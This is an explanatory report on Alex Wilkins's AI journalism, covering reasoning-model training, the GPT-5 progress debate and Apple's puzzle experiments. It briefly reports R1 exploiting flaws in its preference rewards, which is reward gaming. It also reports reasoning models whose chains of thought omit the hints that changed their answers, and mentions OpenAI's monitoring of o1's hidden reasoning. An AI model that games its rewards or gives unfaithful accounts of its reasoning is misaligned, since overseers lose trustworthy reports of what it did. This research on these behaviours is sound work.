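# Alex Wilkins's reporting on reasoning models and the limits of their reasoning

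## Who Alex Wilkins is and what a reasoning model does

Alex Wilkins is a news reporter who covers space, physics and artificial intelligence for New Scientist, a British weekly magazine. He lectures for the tour company Kirker Holidays, whose undated biography, *Alex Wilkins*, describes him as a physicist by training with more than six years in science and technology journalism. It also credits him with a regular New Scientist column on AI. In his AI reporting, he returns to two disputes: whether language models reason and how fast they are improving.

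The text of Wilkins's New Scientist articles was not available, so this account attributes to him only what independent publications report. It cannot list the researchers he quoted or describe anything he may have written about the models o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 or about Apple's 2025 paper on reasoning models. Garrison Lovely quotes and disputes Wilkins's article on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published in Obsolete. New Scientist's December 2024 article on o3 and a test of AI reasoning is by Jeremy Hsu, not Wilkins.

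Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it answers. This can help because each new token depends on all the text before it, so later steps can use earlier partial results. Writing a longer text also means the model does more computation on the question.

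Users could already get ordinary language models to do some of this by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Developers train reasoning models to do it by default, mostly through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, but not the training data (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025). It also published the method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so R1 is the best example to follow.

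DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and computer code. It first used reinforcement learning alone to turn this model into an experimental one, R1-Zero. The training questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and nearly all had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

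Each question came with a short instruction to write the reasoning and then the answer, between set markers. The model then made 16 separate attempts, which differed because it picks each token partly at random. A checker compared each final answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Attempts that followed the format earned a second reward of equal weight. No person or program graded the reasoning steps.

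Take "What is 17 × 24?", with four attempts instead of 16. The example is invented, but the scoring follows DeepSeek's rule.

| Attempt | Written working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 = 398 | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 17 × 25 = 425; 425 − 25 = 400 | 400 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 17 × 20 = 350; 17 × 4 = 58; 350 + 58 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +1 |

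The last column comes from a formula that scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. The mean reward and the standard deviation in the example are both 0.5, so a correct attempt gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1. (If all four attempts keep to the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.) The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of attempts 1 and 4 more likely and the text of attempts 2 and 3 less likely. It keeps the change small by capping the benefit from shifting an attempt's probability too far in one update and by penalising drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

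Scoring by group has a useful side effect. If only one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong attempt gets about −0.26, so a rare success on a hard question pulls strongly. But if all the attempts are wrong there is nothing to prefer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed the R1 paper, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*: with no correct guess there is "no learning signal whatsoever". The method therefore needs a base model that is already a decent guesser. (A group in which every attempt is right teaches nothing either.)

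Both products in attempt 4 are wrong, but the errors happen to cancel, so it gets the same reward as attempt 1. Attempt 2 loses credit for its correct first step. Over many questions, sound working should still earn more reward, because it reaches the right answer more often than lucky working does. But this is a statistical tendency, and the reward doesn't check any particular step.

DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 updates with 32 questions in each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (Mercer and colleagues give 71.0%, the figure in the paper's first version.) Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The chains of thought grew longer during training, and the word "wait" suddenly became much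 more frequent in passages where the model went back over its work. DeepSeek's researchers call this an "aha moment" and treat it as evidence that reflection can emerge without being taught.

The effect does not seem unique to DeepSeek. Mercer and colleagues describe a replication at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that used a far smaller model, a different learning algorithm and only 8,000 mathematics examples. The model's AIME score doubled, from 16.7% to 33.3%.

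But R1-Zero's output was awkward to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make R1, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had human annotators rewrite some in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in that style. It trained the base model on thousands of these examples before any reinforcement learning. Later stages added a reward for keeping to one language, further training on general writing tasks, and rewards from models that approximated human preferences. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because the model began to exploit flaws in them when they were used for longer.

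The later training stages did little for mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about two points above R1-Zero. On a test of following instructions, the score rose from 46.6% to 83.3%. The later stages mostly produced a model that people could use and whose working they could read. R1 writes "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun at all. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this "vivid" reasoning style mainly reflects heuristics that DeepSeek engineered, does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence, and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

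When someone uses the finished model, there is no checker or reward, and the weights stay fixed. The model receives a question, writes a chain of thought, and then gives an answer. R1 tends to write more for hard questions than for easy ones, though DeepSeek found that it still wrote too much for some simple ones.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1 and o3

OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024, four months before R1, and told the public much less about it. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, but gives no algorithm, reward rule or account of the training questions. Its main technical claim is that accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more computation while answering. The charts behind that claim plot computation on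 a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation.

On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI put its earlier model GPT-4o at 12%, though an appendix to the same post lists 9.3% for a single attempt. The three o1 scores come from the same model and differ only in the number of attempts and the way of choosing among them, so both matter when reading any headline score.

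OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and keeping the chain of thought unaltered so that the company could monitor it for signs of manipulation.

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both training computation and reasoning at the time of answering by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. It had also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools such as web search or a Python interpreter, so a chain of thought could include running a program and reading the output. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes the training data only in broad terms, as public internet text, material from partners, and material from users and human trainers.

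All three models have since been superseded. OpenAI has retired o1-preview, deprecated o1, and removed o3 from ChatGPT, and DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. The older models matter here because the debate over whether such models "reason" developed in response to them.

### Three claims in one word

Saying that a model can reason may mean that it solves hard problems, that it applies a method reliably whatever the size of the problem, or that the steps it writes down produce its answer. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle whether the others are true.

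The AIME results are direct evidence that a model can solve hard problems. Kambhampati told Science News that when AI researchers say a model reasons, they mean it does well on reasoning benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). He objects that such a test cannot distinguish working an answer out from remembering it, because the questions may have been in the model's training text. This objection carries weight against a single score, but less against R1-Zero's improvement, since the base model was trained on the same web pages and still scored only 15.6%. But Kambhampati has another explanation that fits the improvement quite well. If the right answer is already among the base model's likelier guesses, training can make it the most likely one, which raises accuracy without giving the model a new procedure.

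Reliability at any size is a stricter demand. Someone who knows long multiplication can work out 17 × 24 and, with enough paper and patience, the product of two twenty-digit numbers, because the procedure is the same. An exam with a fixed set of questions hardly tests this, and neither does a reward for the final answer. Apple's researchers tested it in 2025 with puzzles they could enlarge step by step. DeepSeek had already found that R1 was sensitive to the wording of prompts, and that giving it a few solved examples before the question consistently made its results worse. This gave some grounds for doubting R1's reliability, since solved examples would not throw off a person with a dependable method.

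The claim about written steps concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought shows what produced the answer. One common experiment adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark favouring one option of a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced its answer, and the experimenters check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Models trained by reinforcement learning mention it less than 20% of the time, according to the survey of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a related experiment in which reordering the options cut accuracy by up to 36%, while the models' explanations never mentioned the order and justified whichever option the models had chosen.

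*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the comparison used only one type of hint and one benchmark.

A model that leaves out a hint has given an incomplete account of its answer, but the steps it did write may still have helped produce that answer. To test this, researchers cut the chain of thought short or plant a mistake in it and see whether the answer changes. The results depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which the written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and other work in which models keep producing text long after the answer is settled. A large model can probably produce 408 without writing any steps, so the steps in the multiplication example might not affect its answer, but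 it would almost certainly need them to multiply twenty-digit numbers.

OpenAI planned to monitor o1 through its hidden chain of thought, assuming that chain was "faithful and legible". DeepSeek could train for legibility directly, using rewritten examples and a reward for keeping to one language. Its published rewards for mathematics are for a correct answer and the right format, and attempt 4 would have earned both.

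## The GPT-5 article and the claim that progress was slowing

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. New Scientist headlined Wilkins's article about it "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". In his critique for Obsolete later that month, Lovely quotes one sentence from the article, in which Wilkins wrote that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4, but that on many benchmarks the difference was "smaller than the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4".

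The headline goes further than the sentence. A smaller leap between two products means slower progress only if it took at least as long as the leap before it, and only if the benchmarks had room to register more. (Magazine editors often write the headlines, and Lovely doesn't report who wrote this one.)

### The benchmarks Wilkins named

Lovely asked Wilkins which benchmarks he meant. Wilkins replied that it is hard to compare models released years apart because many of the old benchmarks have fallen out of use. He gave as examples MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

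| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | a few points more |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |

This is a fair defence of the sentence. The gain shrank from 42 points to a few on MMLU, and from 67 points to 26.4 on HumanEval. Wilkins raised the main weakness of the comparison himself. Lovely had the same problem when he looked for GPT-4's results on the eight benchmarks behind a recent composite score. He found only one, and it was for a later version of the model. Two tests are weak support for "many", but few tests could have given all three models a meaningful score.

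Lovely objects that a benchmark has no room for another large gain once models score near the maximum, a problem known as saturation. GPT-4 left only 14 points to gain on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval, so even a GPT-5 with perfect scores would have gained less on each than GPT-4 did. The smaller gains are therefore not evidence of a slowdown.

Counting errors avoids some of this problem. On HumanEval, GPT-3 failed every problem, GPT-4 failed 33% and GPT-5 failed 6.6%. GPT-4 cut errors threefold and GPT-5 cut them fivefold, so GPT-5 made the larger improvement by this measure. The MMLU results still support Wilkins. GPT-4 cut errors there from 56% to 14%, a factor of four, and GPT-5 would have needed to score 96.5% to match that.

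Error counts can mislead at both ends of the scale. A score of zero doesn't show how far GPT-3 was from solving its first problem, so the threefold cut may understate GPT-4's improvement. Near the ceiling, small differences turn into large ratios. The research group Epoch AI lists a HumanEval score of 99% for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that came out before GPT-5. Taken literally, that would make o4-mini more than six times as reliable as GPT-5 at programming. Differences in how people ran the test are a more likely explanation, and they could distort the fivefold figure too. Neither error rates nor percentage points measure the pace of AI progress in general, but error rates are more useful to someone who has to check a model's work, and percentage points show how many more of the test's problems a model can solve.

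Lovely's main counterexample is SWE-bench Verified, a harder test built on real programming problems. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of them and GPT-5 solved 65%. The improvement is large whether it is measured as a gain of 62 points, a 23-fold rise in problems solved, or a less than threefold cut in errors. But Lovely gives no score for GPT-3, so the example can't show whether this leap was larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The test also has the opposite bias to HumanEval, because a benchmark that suits one generation of models will nearly always make that generation's leap look larger. If GPT-4 Turbo solved only 2.8% of the problems, GPT-3 could have trailed it by at most 2.8 points.

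Epoch AI accepted this and picked different benchmarks for each leap, favouring widely cited ones on which the earlier model had struggled. It found dramatic improvements both times. This is a reasonable way to capture how each release felt to people following the field, which was Epoch AI's aim, but a poor way to rank the two leaps, because the chosen benchmarks left plenty of room for improvement in both cases. Epoch AI also cautions that percentage points are uneven units, since going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than from 50% to 55%.

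### One scale for three models

Lovely's better evidence is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a range of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form the curve is

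$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$ the model has an even chance. GPT-5's horizon is two hours and 17 minutes, and its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. A curve through those two points gives it roughly a one-in-four chance on an eight-hour task.

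The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works. It also averages very uneven results. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The scale has no maximum score, so it can cover all three models. The horizons below are METR's, as Lovely reports them. The last two columns are calculated from these figures and the release dates.

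| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Rise | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 33-fold | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27-fold | 6.1 months |

Lovely concedes that the horizon's 27-fold rise with GPT-5, after a 33-fold rise with GPT-4, "suggests a relative slowdown", while noting that GPT-5 arrived after a shorter gap. He concedes slightly too much, because the shorter gap means the horizon doubled a little faster before GPT-5 than before GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the rises at 36-fold for GPT-4 and 25-fold for GPT-5, which matches a GPT-4 horizon of 5.4 minutes instead of 5, and considers both consistent with the longer trend.

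Differences this small are weak evidence anyway. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. For instance, counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

A more awkward problem for Lovely's case is METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold rises.

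Of the 4.8 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5, 2.6 fell within that easy stretch, between five minutes and 30. Of the 5.1 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, only 1.3 fell within it, above two minutes. Leaving out the easy stretch, GPT-4 gained 3.7 doublings in 34 months, or one every nine months, and GPT-5 gained 2.2 in 29 months, or one every 13. That would be a real slowdown. The calculation is crude, because the stretch is only nearly flat and Fithian's method would also change the horizons themselves. But it means that the time horizons don't refute Wilkins's sentence as clearly as Lovely's percentages suggest.

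In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that disputes of this kind have no clear answer. Calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. No measure of AI capability has that property. This weakens confident claims that progress has stalled as well as those that it is exponential.

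### Why the step looked small

Most people who tried GPT-5 in August 2025 had already used models newer than the GPT-4 of 2023. Lovely thinks this explains much of the disappointment, because reviewers compared GPT-5 with rivals only weeks or months old. *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), lists METR's time horizons for those rivals, which support his explanation. OpenAI's o3 had reached one hour and 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, the previous leader, one hour and 50 minutes. GPT-5 was 25% ahead of Grok 4 and 49% ahead of o3. But o3 was less than four months old, so even that modest-looking gain was in line with a doubling every six or seven months.

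Product names added to the impression that progress was slowing. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 with double-digit gains on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. Lovely suggests that the company could have called that model GPT-5, which would have made the leap look far larger with no change in the technology.

Specialists were unimpressed too. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, published comments from five of them in its *expert reaction to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT-5*. Edoardo Ponti of the University of Edinburgh called most of the advances "compelling but far from the dramatic leaps" of some earlier releases. Mike Cook of King's College London called the launch "quite muted" and complained that OpenAI had shown little evidence. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds, who hadn't yet been able to try the model, saw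 no real step change and thought a shortage of new training data might be partly why. Jeff Dalton, also at Edinburgh, came closest to Wilkins's sentence when he described "a significant incremental upgrade, smaller than the GPT-3 to GPT-4 leap".

There is no sign that Wilkins spoke to any of the five, but their comments show that his sentence was well within expert opinion that week. The comments don't support the headline, since none of the five said that AI progress as a whole was slowing. Dalton, citing OpenAI's numbers, also said that errors in everyday chat had fallen from about 20% to 5%, and he expected people to notice the difference in daily use.

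### Progress since August 2025

By April 2026, Epoch AI had enough data to test the headline directly. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, to each of four measures of capability. It fitted the curves to data up to a given date, checked how well they predicted the following months, then repeated this with later dates. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon. Two straight lines described the progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

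That dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. On these measures, progress was already speeding up when New Scientist ran the headline, although Epoch AI had eight more months of data to work with. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI had only about a year of scores on it from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

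Newer time horizons also suggest that progress wasn't slowing. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's figure would have given about four hours by then. This growth is also above 30 minutes, outside the easy stretch that Fithian found. The comparison is rough, because METR (2026) had moved to a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out GPT-3, which can't use the current testing tools without significant changes, so there is no updated version of the 33-fold figure.

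Then METR's own test began to saturate. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, it introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results on work that requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

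The most direct evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks ending in late October 2026, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This suggests that progress did not slow after the GPT-5 launch, at least at Anthropic. Because the baseline period includes the month of the launch, the estimate can't show whether progress at that time was faster or slower than in the GPT-4 years.

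The size of the acceleration depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged.

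METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check its reasons because Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) examines whether the claim is plausible. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace, since progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The two numbers are surprisingly close, but self-reports are weak evidence here, because Lovely mentions an earlier METR experiment in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down even though the programmers thought they were helping.

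*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is the strongest recent challenge to this picture. It compares the METR trend with data OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. Extending the trend to September 2026 gives tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. METR never measured 26.7 hours, and it has long said that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that models do worse on messy ones. Still, a gap of that size is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job one can hand to a model.

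Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That doesn't mean it grew more slowly than before, though, and five months of data from 2026 can't show whether performance on messy, real work was improving faster or slower when GPT-5 came out.

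## Apple's puzzle experiments and the dispute over what they show

A time horizon doesn't show whether a model could keep using the same method on a larger version of a task. In June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known test of this, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They later presented it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The Apple researchers chose puzzles partly because they distrusted exam scores. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, so the newer exam may have been easier. Models did worse on it, possibly because questions from the 2024 exam had leaked into their training text. With a puzzle, researchers can increase the size step by step under the same rules and use a simulator to check every move.

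| Puzzle | Task | Size (n) | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | Discs | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a row with one empty square, moving only forward | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too | Actor–agent pairs | 11 for three pairs |
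| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given layout, moving only the top ones | Blocks | Depends on the layout |

The main comparison tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its chain of thought switched on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 against V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. None of the models could run code. An attempt succeeded only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

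### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero, which the Apple researchers call accuracy collapse. The reasoning models reached that point at larger puzzle sizes than the ordinary models did.

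The simulator also checked the solutions that Claude tried in its chain of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on to write wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found the right solution late, after many wrong ones, and past the collapse point it never found one.

The researchers measured reasoning effort as the number of tokens in the chain of thought. Effort rose with the size of the puzzle until just before the collapse and then fell, even though the models were mostly far below their token limits. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

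When the researchers wrote the solution method into the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This was also surprising, because following a method should take much less work than finding one.

Solution length didn't predict difficulty from one puzzle to another. Claude could get more than 100 moves into a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but only about four moves into a River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. The Apple researchers suspect that the web has few worked examples of larger River Crossings.

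### What length does to accuracy

A long solution gives a model more chances to slip. If each move is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution with $n$ discs is

$$P = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven, eight and ten discs need 127, 255 and 1,023 moves. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would solve them 88%, 77% and 36% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply as discs are added, even if the model applies its method equally well throughout. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) criticise Apple in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* for not comparing its results with such a baseline.

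The baseline doesn't explain Claude's results, though. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if errors are independent, accuracy at eight discs should be roughly the square of accuracy at seven. Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, puts Claude at just under 80% on seven discs. That would give about 64% at eight, but Claude solved almost none of the eight-disc puzzles. R1 fits the formula better. It solved 18.2% at eight discs, which would give about 3% at nine, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts, and its accuracy did collapse at nine.

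The position of the first wrong move supports the same conclusion as Claude's scores. An 80% success rate on seven discs implies about one error in 570 moves. On eight discs, the Apple researchers found that the first error typically came around move 40. Adding one disc seems to have made an error on each move more than ten times as likely, which a fixed error rate can't explain.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a way to explain a steeper fall without any loss of reasoning. They also found that the independent-error formula fits real data poorly. In their model, small errors build up in attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one. The output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and a number of plausible directions for an error. With two directions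 it reduces to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the length of the task. Because $c$ is squared, doubling the length does more damage than it would if errors were independent. The last column below applies this to Tower of Hanoi, counting moves as length. It is an illustration and not a fit to Apple's data.

| Discs | Moves | 99.9% of moves right | Independent errors, starting from 80% | Accumulating errors, starting from 80% |
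|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 64% | 33% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 17% | 2% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks, using 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the tasks well and failed completely on one. Even 33% is well above Claude's result at eight discs, but the comparison shows that a steep fall in accuracy is poor evidence that a model has no method.

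Random choice of tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. When the Apple researchers made R1 pick the most likely token every time, it collapsed at eight discs instead of nine.

None of this explains the fall in effort, because more frequent mistakes alone would not shorten a model's chain of thought. One possible cause is that no attempt at a very large puzzle ever earns a reward in training, so training doesn't favour longer attempts. This is a guess, and Apple's experiments didn't test it.

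### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the most widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with Anthropic's Claude Opus. It argues that the models ran out of tokens. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows at most 12 or 13 discs. Khan and colleagues assume eight tokens per move, arrive at 13 discs, and say that this matches the point where the models failed in Apple's tests.

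The models began to collapse at seven or eight discs, well before they would have reached the token limit. Marcus makes this point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, noting that eight discs need only 255 moves. By Lawsen's count, that is 2,550 tokens, about 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes early and suggests that the models chose to stop. He cites a transcript in which a model breaks off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, and perhaps some of the fall in effort, but it doesn't explain an illegal move at move 40.

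Lawsen later acknowledged in an essay that the paper was a joke, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that he never meant it as a genuine rebuttal. Marcus emphasized this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But Lawsen's paper correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, and that Apple had marked models as failing those puzzles. Apple's revised paper drops them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. Neither change affects the main result, since most models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs.

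### Whether tools should count

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The Apple researchers reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training text, so reproducing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They compare it to using software in a calculus exam. Marcus uses the same comparison and adds that a language model's need for code supports his long-standing case for combining neural networks with symbolic programs.

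Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer have an example that is harder to dismiss. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed a River Crossing puzzle with five pairs, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the fault and switched to a different strategy. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tools but gave an invalid solution without noticing. This is one case study, but o4-mini did more here than recall a program.

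Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT include a code interpreter. Someone deciding whether to use the product has no good reason to judge the model alone. But Apple was testing whether the model could follow a long procedure in its own text, and success with Python doesn't show whether it can.

### Whether failures can show an absence

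In Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that individual failures "cannot be a proof of absence" of reasoning, which he defines as drawing conclusions by making inferences from observations. People can reason and still fail long puzzles. He compares the models' drop in effort to a student's leaving a brutal exam early after running out of ideas.

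Mirzadeh had already told Marcus that Apple's argument rested on what the models wrote and on the fact that supplying the algorithm didn't help, not on a claim that humans have no limits. Marcus grants that many people would fail at eight discs, but replies that we build computers to do what people can't do reliably. He is more worried that a model can succeed at six discs and collapse by eight, because a user who tests the small case gets no warning about the larger one.

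Lambert is right that the models' failures in Apple's experiments can't show that models never reason. But they are good evidence against the claim that the tested models could apply a method reliably at any puzzle size. Most of Apple's data concern this narrower question, though the paper's title can be read as saying that models don't reason at all.

### Tests on newer models

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck calls the results "wrong" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) and attributes them to a training quirk in obsolete models. "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue," he says. He gives no data, but says it would be interesting to revisit the results.

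The replications so far used older models. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at a Spanish robotics centre repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests. The Decoder reports that they largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed the interpretation. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer chains of thought didn't reliably help.

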